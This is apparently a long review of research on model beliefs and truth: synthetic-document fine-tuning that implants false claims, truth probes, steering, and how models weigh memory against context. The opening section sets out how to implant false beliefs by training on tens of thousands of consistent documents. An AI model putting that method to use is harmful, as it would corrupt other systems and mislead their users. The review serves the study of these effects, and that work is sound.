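In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models on false claims. They wrote detailed accounts of worlds in which 24 false claims were true, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if the claim were true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

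The model repeated the false claims and also applied them in other tasks, such as using the false temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven. Telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense lowered its agreement with the claims only slightly. It still agreed with most of them after four rounds of argument with another model. In a test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning didn't help either. The model sometimes mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice, but still answered 450°F.

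Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were harder to implant. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but labeled it false when asked to find errors in a text. The probability the original model assigned to a false claim was a good predictor of how well the training would work. Implanting most of the plausible claims took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

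Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents. Consistency and direct statements of the claim made the training more effective, and a greater variety of documents helped the model apply the claim to indirect questions. Citing famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference. This seems to conflict with the experiments on reliable sources, but the sources in those experiments disagreed, and their labels helped predict which version would recur. Here every document about the claim agreed, so the model didn't need a famous name to choose between versions. With forty thousand documents in agreement, a famous name may also have had little further effect.

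Models hold a false claim less firmly when it appears in the prompt than when they are fine-tuned on it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training models to treat facts listed in the prompt as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but when challenged, the trained models still backed down more than models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

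### Misconceptions and the limits of prediction

Popular misconceptions are false claims that many people have written in much the same form. TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, checked whether models repeat them when answering questions such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. Larger models of the time generally gave fewer true answers than smaller ones, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better.

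Scores have risen since, but they are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter base models scored 35.2% after standard training and 38.5% after training with domain names, though 50% more data alone gave 37.8%. In *ConflictScore* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 85.03 on TruthfulQA when it rewrote its answers using retrieved documents. Having a model judge the trustworthiness of those documents first raised the score only to 85.19. A model with documents can read the correction in them, so its score is weak evidence of what it learned in training. The questions have also been public for five years, and newer models may have trained on the answers.

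Prediction can still teach a model that a misconception is false if believers and debunkers write differently, or if the believers also make other mistakes that the model can recognise. It can also favour the truth when errors are inconsistent with one another, as Krestnikov's random errors were. The model has much less evidence of an error when the same error recurs in otherwise reliable text. Suppose an old guidebook misprinted a bridge's opening year as 1932, and dozens of otherwise careful websites copied it. In training, 1932 would look like a well-documented fact, and a single page from the county archive giving the correct year, 1931, would look like the mistake.

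## Whether models carry an internal signal of truth

A model that repeats the misprinted year for the bridge might still compute an internal signal that the year is doubtful. Ravfogel and colleagues showed in their toy world how a truth signal can form during training. Researchers look for one in full-size models by training probes on the models' activations.

### How to build a truth probe

The researcher starts with statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". For each statement, the researcher records the model's activations at one layer, usually at the last token, because information from the whole sentence has reached that point. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per statement.

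The simplest probe takes the average activations of the true statements and subtracts the average of the false ones. The result is called a truth direction. To score a new statement, the probe multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and adds the products. Suppose each statement had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The direction is (2, −1), and a statement with activations (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7. The cutoff is 2.5, the score of the point halfway between the two averages, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

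Researchers can also fit a linear classifier, which finds the direction that best separates true training statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) warn in *The Geometry of Truth* that this direction can tilt away from truth to cancel out another feature that varies among the statements.

A probe trained on statements about cities may have learned something specific to cities rather than truth in general, so it needs to be tested on topics it hasn't seen. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gets 0.5, a perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0.

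A probe has so many numbers to work with that it might find a pattern in anything. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights. Probes trained on its activations for statements about animals scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the model with its original weights.

### Finding a direction without labels

A labeled probe needs someone who already knows which statements are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each question twice, once with each answer. It subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for "no", so that the probe can't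 simply detect the word. It then looks for a direction that minimizes

(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

where p_yes and p_no are the probabilities the probe gives to the two versions being true. The first term is zero when they add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 50% every time, so the second term penalizes indecision. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 cost only 0.01.

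Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was early evidence that a model's activations can point to the right answer when its output is wrong.

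However, any property that one answer has and the other lacks will satisfy the formula, whether or not that property is truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. The method also doesn't show which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the more accurate one.

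### True statements and likely ones

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements labeled true or false and found that the probes transferred well between unrelated topics. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") were more than 95% accurate at classifying statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

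True statements are usually also likely text. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words, so a probe that detected only plausibility would do well on both.

When a statement contains "not", the more probable wording tends to be false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model's most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe on plausibility alone, using nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. It did well on plain statements about Spanish words but worse than chance where likely statements tended to be false. Probes trained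 on true and false statements did better overall, so the activations carry information beyond the text's plausibility. Marks and Tegmark concede that this information could still reflect whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true, because all their statements were simple and uncontroversial.

Earlier probes had failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks on the activations of LLaMA 30B, following a method by Azaria and Mitchell. After training on six other topics, these probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were 37% to 41% accurate, worse than guessing. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training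 set, accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that merely correlated with truth in the training statements. For example, a probe would make errors like these if it responded to the link between "earth" and "orbits the sun" but was barely affected by "doesn't".

Bao and colleagues argue that the fault lay in the model and not in the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

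| Model | Topics where the probes beat chance on negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The type of probe also made little difference in the more capable models, so consistent truth directions seem to appear as models improve. However, the bar for success was low, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted.

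The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements about cities at different layers of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new plain statements, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds. The choice of layer doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. Their older model or less tidy statements may explain it.

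### When truth has to be worked out

A model can check "The city of Paris is in France" by recalling one fact. Poulis and colleagues studied what happens when it must combine several, using statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

Probes trained on single facts worked on negated facts and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but they transferred poorly to the five-city lists. A probe trained on two-city lists also transferred poorly, with an AUROC of 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations carried some signal, but not along the same direction. Performance began to drop at lists of three cities. Similarly, in arithmetic, probes separated right from wrong answers to sums with one operation, but a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

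Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer these questions. The models may have failed to work out the count, or they may have stored it in a form a linear probe can't read. The four models were also small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

The wording of the prompt also changed the directions. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before a statement about a single fact, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. But the question helped some probes transfer. A probe trained on two-operation sums did poorly on factual statements until the question was added, when its average AUROC reached 0.96.

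Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found a similar limit when they probed models' own answers. Their probes detected errors better than existing methods did, but the signal carried over only between tasks that need the same skill. To work out the bridge's date from three contradictory documents of different reliability, a model has to combine evidence, which is closer to counting cities than to recalling where Paris is. A probe that detects errors well in recalled facts may be of little use there.

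### Rare truths and familiar falsehoods

If probes detect familiarity, they should do worse on obscure facts and classify popular errors as true. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested the first prediction on three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They added "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was right. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with each word, so an answer's length or style alone could not indicate whether the word was right.

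The design does not prevent a probe from relying on an answer's length or familiarity instead of its truth. If short or familiar answers are more often correct, the probe can still beat chance by accepting "True" after those answers and "False" after long or unfamiliar ones.

The probes trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, scored 0.69 to 0.76 on new questions from that set and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things. The score fell from 0.73 to 0.57 for the Qwen model but only from 0.69 to 0.68 for the Llama model. Part of the drop may come from how answers were graded, because the models often replied to PopQA questions by asking for clarification, which counted as a wrong answer.

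Bhandari and colleagues also found that one direction doesn't capture the whole signal. Small neural networks usually beat linear probes. When the researchers compressed the Gemma model's activations from 2,304 numbers to 16, the probe kept 72% of its advantage over chance on TriviaQA but had no significant advantage left on PopQA.

Familiar falsehoods are harder to detect. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated errors that draw on associations the model has learned, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia, from errors that don't. Activations for the first kind largely overlapped with those for correct answers, so standard detectors missed these errors. Errors without a learned association formed distinct clusters and were easy to detect. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is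 recalling something, not whether it is true. A probe would therefore probably classify the misprinted year for the bridge as true, since the model would recall it in the same way as a real fact.

Many early tests contained no errors of this kind. Servedio (2025) criticizes earlier work for relying on unrealistic synthetic statements and builds a harder test from plausible true and false statements.

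### Do the activations hold more than the answer shows?

Even a genuine truth signal would add little if the model's output already revealed it. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared an internal signal with the log-probability of the answer's words on multiple-choice science questions. They computed a direction from 50 questions by subtracting the average activations of the wrong answers from those of the right ones, then used it to score 1,999 question-answer pairs in Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The direction had an AUROC of 0.693, meaning that a right answer outscored a wrong one about 69% of the time. The log-probability had an AUROC of 0.578.

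Armstrong and colleagues also used such directions to choose among the answer options in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy was higher than when choosing by log-probability, by up to 32 percentage points on the science questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. The TruthfulQA gains required a direction computed from TruthfulQA questions. In the three smallest models, the direction from the science questions improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points. The researchers conclude that the activations contain more information about correctness than the output reflects. But log-probability also depends on an answer's wording, so it is a weak baseline.

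The direction didn't help with free-form answers. When Armstrong and colleagues used it to choose among five answers that a model had written to each TriviaQA question, 35.3% of the choices were right. Taking the model's most probable answer gave 36.0%, and perfect choices among the five would have given 46.7%.

Comparisons with stronger baselines have found small gains from using activations. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to an output-based error detector raised its AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. The gain was at most 0.004 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, where the detector was already close to perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared activations with simple features of the prompt as predictors of a correct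 answer. The activations added about 3 percentage points or less, which was within the noise.

A probe may also be detecting how hard the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues used a model's activations on a question to predict whether the model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, a different model's activations worked about as well. Ashuach and colleagues suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right.

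The best evidence on the other side comes from estimates of economic statistics. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a language model's activations and a few dozen known values often gave better estimates than the language model's written answer, particularly for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. After training on other statistics, the linear model could even beat the written answer on a statistic for which it had no known values, so it was not just learning the right scale from examples.

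### Whether the signal drives the answer

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether a truth direction affects the output, researchers add it to the model's activations as it runs (called steering) and see what changes.

Marks and Tegmark showed Llama 2 models a statement followed by "This statement is:" and measured the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. They added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. An effect of 0 means that nothing changed. An effect of 1 means that the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. The 13-billion-parameter model gave these results on statements about Spanish words:

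| Direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Linear classifier, same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first two directions came from the same statements and classified the Spanish words about equally well, but one had roughly twice the effect of the other, so a direction's accuracy as a probe is a poor guide to its influence on the model. The direction in the last row came from text with no facts in it, which casts doubt on the claim that the model was responding to truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this direction worked because true statements about Spanish words are nearly always likely ones too. The experiment also changed only the model's verdict on a statement, not an answer that relies on it.

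Sadeghi and Becker (2026) came closer to testing answers in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They steered three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and measured how much the true answer's probability rose relative to that of the most probable false answer. Stronger steering has larger effects on all of a model's output, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, but steering with them shifted the answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference of means, which was a much worse probe.

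In a second experiment, Sadeghi and Becker computed a direction for "unknown" by comparing PopQA questions that a model could answer with those it couldn't. They let the models answer "I don't know" and steered them towards the "unknown" direction. When a model had been giving varied wrong answers to a question, steering raised its abstention rate by 18 to 44 percentage points. When it had repeated the same wrong answer in at least four of five further tries, the rise was only 2 to 5 points. Steering seldom produced the right answer, even for questions that the model had answered correctly on another try. It corrected 3% to 11% of those errors, while steering in a random direction corrected 6% to 9%.

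## How new evidence changes an answer the model already favours

Steering changes a model's activations directly. In ordinary use, challenges to a model's answer come as text: a document, a tool's output, or a user's statement that the answer is wrong.

### Early results on stubborn and yielding models

Early research suggested that the better a model knows a fact, the less likely it is to change its answer when given contrary evidence. Yu and colleagues (2023) gave small models false statements, such as that London is the capital of Poland. The models kept the memorised answer more often for countries that people write about a lot.

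When Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models, the pattern held in 17 but was absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Those two may have trained on so much text that they memorised facts about obscure countries as firmly as those about famous ones, or the word counts used to measure fame may not match their training data. Larger models generally kept more memorised answers, partly because the smallest had memorised few or none. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test set, even with no false statement in the prompt. Rewording the prompt from "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" to "Of course, the capital of Poland is" also changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer, by 95 percentage points.

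Other early results seemed to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped the correct name in a passage for a wrong one, and models still gave their stored answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models gave that answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to coherence, because a passage with one swapped name still contains details that fit the original name. The models had also changed in those three years, but Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar effect with the models held fixed. In all 31 models, a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more probable than a single sentence did.

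### What tips the balance in newer models

Jeripity Venkata also tested five more recent models on 450 PopQA questions, such as who directed a given film, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how famous each subject was. The prompt contained one false sentence, which named the wrong director, for example. This sentence came either with the question or after the model had given its own answer. The table shows how often the models followed the false sentence. Its last column comes from a separate test on 100 questions, in which the prompt included an instruction to use the model's own knowledge and not the document.

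| Model | Famous subject, sentence alone | Famous subject, after own answer | Obscure subject, after own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 95.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 94.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 84.6% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 64.4% | 70.8% |

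Fame made little difference in four of the models when the false sentence came alone, but it mattered once the model's own answer was in the conversation, except in Gemini. The instruction had the largest effect. All five models followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document, and three of them nearly always ignored it when told to use their own knowledge.

The very high figures in the first column don't show that the models were persuaded. A prompt that states a fact and immediately asks about it looks like a reading exercise, where the right response is to follow the text. The models also answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without the false sentence, so for many questions it had no correct answer to displace.

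Telling a model to ignore a text works less well when the text is a fuller passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) first identified claims that a model made consistently, however they phrased the question. They then showed the model a passage but told it to answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, but only 33.7% of the time when the passage made a plausible case for another answer. When the passage was implausible, such as one attributing the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to an alien dance party, the figure was 71.8%. The questions came from collections in which more than one answer is acceptable, so GPT-5.2 didn't necessarily become less truthful when it switched. But the result shows that a plausible passage can influence a model told to disregard it.

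Models also use stored knowledge when they shouldn't. When told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with implausible passages than with ones that matched its stored knowledge. Its accuracy hardly changed on tasks that only required copying a sentence. This problem can also affect grading, because developers often have one model mark another's answers against a reference answer. In one case, the reference answer to a question about whether you can treat toothache at home was "Yes", but GPT-4o marked a matching response as incorrect because the response repeated the passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth.

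Whether a claim comes from the user or a document has a smaller effect. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of the two sources, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice common-sense and maths questions. It attributed the same claim to either the user or a document. In 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, a correct claim raised the odds of a right answer more when it came from the document. Post-training strengthened this preference and reversed the Llama base models' slight preference for users. The gap between sources nearly disappeared when the claims were written to fit each question instead of a fixed template.

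Most of the models were poor at telling correct claims from wrong ones. On average, they adopted a correct claim 78% to 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong, depending on the source and the question set, but resisted a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time when their answer was right. Fine-tuning on a mixture of correct and wrong claims raised Qwen3-8B's resistance to wrong claims from 18% to 67%, but lowered its acceptance of correct ones from 92% to 65%. The model's accuracy when the user and the document disagreed rose from 59.9% to 73.7%.

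### A formula for the final odds

Counting how often each side wins doesn't show how much weight the model gave each one. Kawada and Kellis tried to measure this in more than ten million trials on twelve open models. They start with the model's probability distribution over answers before it sees any evidence. To get this distribution, they give the model a prompt containing only the problem and use the token probabilities to compute how likely it is to write "Answer: 137", "Answer: 127" and so on.

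Evidence then proposes one of the answers. Kawada and Kellis model the odds of that answer against any other as

final odds = (odds before)^w × e^φ

The exponent w, the prior weight, sets how much of its original preference the model keeps. The evidence tilt, φ, is how strongly the evidence moves the model toward the proposed answer. It depends on who supplied the answer, how they worded it, how good the model is at the problem, and any check of the answer that the model actually uses. The final log-odds are w times the original log-odds, plus φ, and for a Bayesian w is exactly 1.

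Suppose a model gives an answer odds of 1 to 9, or 10%, and new evidence multiplies the odds by 4. A Bayesian ends up with odds of 4 to 9, or 31%. With a prior weight of 0.4, the original odds of 1/9 become (1/9)^0.4, or about 0.415. Multiplying by 4 gives 1.66, or 62%, so the model now favours an answer that a Bayesian would still consider unlikely. A low weight pulls every starting preference towards even odds, so even a report that carried no information would raise this answer from 10% to 29%. If the model had started with odds of 9 to 1, the same evidence would raise the answer only from 90% to 91%, while a Bayesian would reach 97%.

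To measure the prior weight, w, Kawada and Kellis showed nine models a series of wrong values for each arithmetic problem and compared the log-odds before and after. The slope of that relationship is w, which ranged from 0.20 in Qwen3-4B to about 0.65 in Llama-3.3-70B. In 51 further combinations of model and subject, including word problems and physics, it was between 0.13 and 0.69.

A prior weight below 1 can correct for overconfidence. Suppose the answers to which a model gives 90% are right only 71% of the time. A weight of 0.4 turns odds of 9 to 1 into 2.4 to 1, which is 71%. Wagner and Abend also object to treating token probabilities as beliefs. But overconfidence can't explain why the weight depends on where the new value comes from. In all nine models, the prior weight was lower when the value came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when a user stated it (0.30 to 0.85). On the same problems,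 Gemma-4-E4B gave its own preference a weight of 0.60 when a user stated the value and 0 when a tool returned it.

The measured tilts multiplied the odds of the proposed answer by at least a thousand, and often by many millions. Factors much larger than the 4 in the example can be reasonable, because a report counts for more when there are many possible wrong answers, as it did with the bridge. If a calculator is right 99% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 1,000 wrong values, its answer should multiply the odds by 99,000.

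The formula is an approximation because it assumes that evidence for one answer doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others. In practice, evidence for one number also made nearby numbers more likely. The formula also requires access to answer probabilities, so nobody has measured a prior weight for models whose probabilities aren't available.

### When a tool repeats the model's own mistake

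Kawada and Kellis's calculator case, in which a tool reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 instead of 127, illustrates why the starting distribution matters. A model could check the last digit with little computation, since 4 × 8 + 5 is 37 and the answer must therefore end in 7. This check rules out 138 but not 137. If the model was already inclined to answer 137, the tool also reinforces a mistake the model might have made alone.

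For each problem, Kawada and Kellis found the wrong answer that a model gave most often in 48 tries without help, then presented that answer to the model as if it came from a tool or a user. The nine models adopted it in 65% to 99% of trials. Gemma-4-31B had the lowest rate, 65%, but it accepted other, similar wrong values in only 6% of trials. A tool that makes the same errors as the model using it is therefore more dangerous than an equally accurate tool that makes different ones.

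Wrong values with the right last digit were also more persuasive. But the models gave those values more probability before seeing any evidence, so this alone doesn't show that they ran the check. Among values that started out equally probable, the last digit still made a clear difference in the Gemma models but almost none in the Llama models.

Whether a wrong report does harm depends on how well the model would have done without it. On problems that a model could almost never solve, a wrong value close to the right one raised its accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, presumably by putting it in the right neighbourhood. Where a model would have been right 76.3% of the time, the same kind of report cut its accuracy to 22.4%. Kawada and Kellis derive the reliability that a source needs in order to be worth consulting:

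(accuracy alone − accuracy after a wrong report) ÷ (accuracy after a right report − accuracy after a wrong report)

If a correct report would raise accuracy on the second group of problems to 95%, the source helps only if it is right more than (76.3 − 22.4) ÷ (95 − 22.4), or about 74%, of the time. For the first group, even a source that is always slightly wrong helps. So no single level of trust in a tool is best for all problems.

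The formula also predicts that order matters. A second message updates the distribution left by the first, so the model discounts the first message along with its original preference. If two contradictory messages each shift the odds by a factor of 4, they cancel out for a Bayesian, but a model with a prior weight of 0.4 favours the later one by 4^0.6, or 2.3 to 1. In the experiments, later messages did count for more, though by less than the formula predicts. Repeating one tool message word for word up to eight times added little, so the models weren't just counting messages.

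### Rejecting an answer and then adopting it

A model could avoid relying on a bad report by checking it first. To test whether models do this, Kawada and Kellis used constraint problems. Each problem is a list of conditions, where a condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that every condition is met. Finding a solution can be hard, but anyone can check a proposed one by going through the conditions in turn.

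Researchers gave twelve models 2,287 proposed solutions that each broke at least one condition of the problem. When asked to judge these proposals and allowed to write out their working, eleven models rejected 90% to 100% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. In separate trials, the researchers asked the models to solve the problems and included the same proposals as a user's suggestion or a tool's output. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had rejected as judges. Qwen3-32B adopted every proposal, although it had rejected them all.

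Because the trials were separate, no model had its own verdict in its context when it answered. The models failed to run a check they could run, but they did not contradict themselves within one conversation. The rejection rates also somewhat overstate the models' ability, because every proposal in that test was bad and a model that always said "invalid" would have scored 100%. On a fairer test of whether single conditions held, eleven of the models scored 67% to 100%, where guessing would score 50%. Some models may also have been unable to find a better answer, since Ministral-3B could solve only 2.6% of the problems unaided.

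Results on science problems varied more. Across 18 combinations of model and task, models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, and the rate was above 80% in 13 of those combinations. The highest rate was 99.4%, for Llama-3.1-70B on finding the stretches of a DNA sequence that could code for a protein. On the easiest check, comparing two DNA strands letter by letter, rejecting a wrong answer did make models less likely to adopt it.

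The models could write up to 4,096 tokens of working before answering, but for ten of the twelve the median was 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B was an exception. It adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to answer at once, 45% when its working was short and 21% when it was long. The longer working may have caused the lower rate, but the model chose how much to write, and the problems on which it wrote more may have differed in other ways.

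### Following the number through the network

Kawada and Kellis traced how a proposed number reaches the answer by copying activations from one run of a model into another. In Llama-3.1-8B, they started with a run whose prompt proposed the model's favourite mistake and replaced some of its activations with those from a run that proposed a different wrong number. The activations that mattered were at the number's place in the prompt in the early layers, and at the point where the model was about to write its answer in the later layers. This change came 79% of the way through the network in Llama-3.1-8B and 81% of the way in Qwen3-8B.

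Blocking the later layers from attending to the proposed number returned the wrong answer to about the probability it had without any evidence, so the original preference was still present. The proposal had worked mostly by promoting the wrong answer and did little to suppress the right one. Llama's acceptance of the number fell from 86% to 33% when the prompt attributed the same number to an unrelated problem, so the model was not merely copying a nearby number.

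The models that ignored the last-digit check still encoded whether a proposed value had the right last digit. A linear probe could detect this from their activations, slightly better in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-4-E4B. Steering along the probe's direction raised Gemma's acceptance of the proposed values from 37% to 53% but had almost no effect in Llama.

A model's stated reasons can be just as loosely connected to its answer. In one experiment on 60 problems, researchers asked Llama whether the proposed value was correct, both before and after it answered. Before answering, it replied yes 58 times. The researchers then altered its activations so that it stopped adopting the value. When asked after answering, it replied all 60 times that the value was incorrect, which matched its new answer. Exchanging only the part of the activations most closely tied to words the model could output had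 no effect on the answer. That finding depends on how the activations are divided, because another method of splitting them left most of the effect in both parts.

### How many observations a belief is worth

The formula starts from a probability, but the same probability can be based on a little evidence or a lot. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both put the chance of heads at 50%. If the next toss is a head, the first should move to 60% and the second only to 51%.

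Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. (This weight is a count of observations, unlike the prior weight w.) For an observer who starts with no idea of the coin's bias, the chance of heads after k heads in n tosses is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

To measure the weight of a belief, Li and colleagues gave a model 64 coin tosses and then 16 new ones. They varied the share of heads in each batch and measured how strongly the model's answer followed each share. The weight is 16 times the ratio of the old share's effect to the new share's effect. For an ideal observer, the old share has a slope of 64/82 and the new one has a slope of 16/82. The ratio is 4, so the weight is 64, which matches the number of old tosses.

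They presented the 64 tosses either as a full list of outcomes or as a summary that gave the number of heads and tails. The two contain the same evidence about the coin. They also asked for the prediction in two ways, as the number of heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or as the chance that the next toss is a head. An ideal observer would give all four combinations a weight of 64. The larger Qwen models gave these:

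| Model | Next 100 tosses, listed | Next 100 tosses, summarised | Next toss, listed | Next toss, summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine open models, which had at least 8 billion parameters, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 when listed and as 9 to 151 when summarised. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. In models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary of 64 tosses often had little more effect than a summary of 8, as if the proportion affected the answer but the total did not.

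The errors nearly disappeared when the models reasoned first. Three of the Qwen models wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then treated the same 64 tosses as 58 to 67 tosses, whether they saw a summary or the full list. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Two of the three proprietary models tested, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also weighed both forms at close to 64, though Claude always reasons before answering. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full list.

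Li and colleagues conclude that a model keeps no running count of the evidence behind an answer, but reassesses its strength from the text in its context each time it answers. They tested this by steering, which can change an answer without adding any text to support it. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, they steered the prediction for the next toss by as much as a real difference in the list of tosses would have moved it. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen, compared with about 42% of a difference that came from real tosses. An unrelated passage of the same length, about a town library, did not remove the steered change. The account fits less well with Qwen3.8-27B, in which a steered prediction held up about as well as one based on real tosses. Most layers in that model pass along a running state instead of looking back at the earlier text.

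All of this concerns coins, where the right weight is known exactly. The finding about summaries could still matter for assistants that compress long conversations or collections of documents. An assistant working from the compressed version may give the same answer as it would from the original, but then change it too easily, or not easily enough, when a new document contradicts it.

### Memory heads and context heads

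Researchers have also looked, mostly among attention heads, for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers from memory or context. Yu and colleagues traced the choice in their capital-city experiment to particular heads. Jin and colleagues (2024) then described "memory heads", which promote the stored answer, and "context heads", which promote the one in the prompt. They could push a model towards one source by switching off the heads that promote the other.

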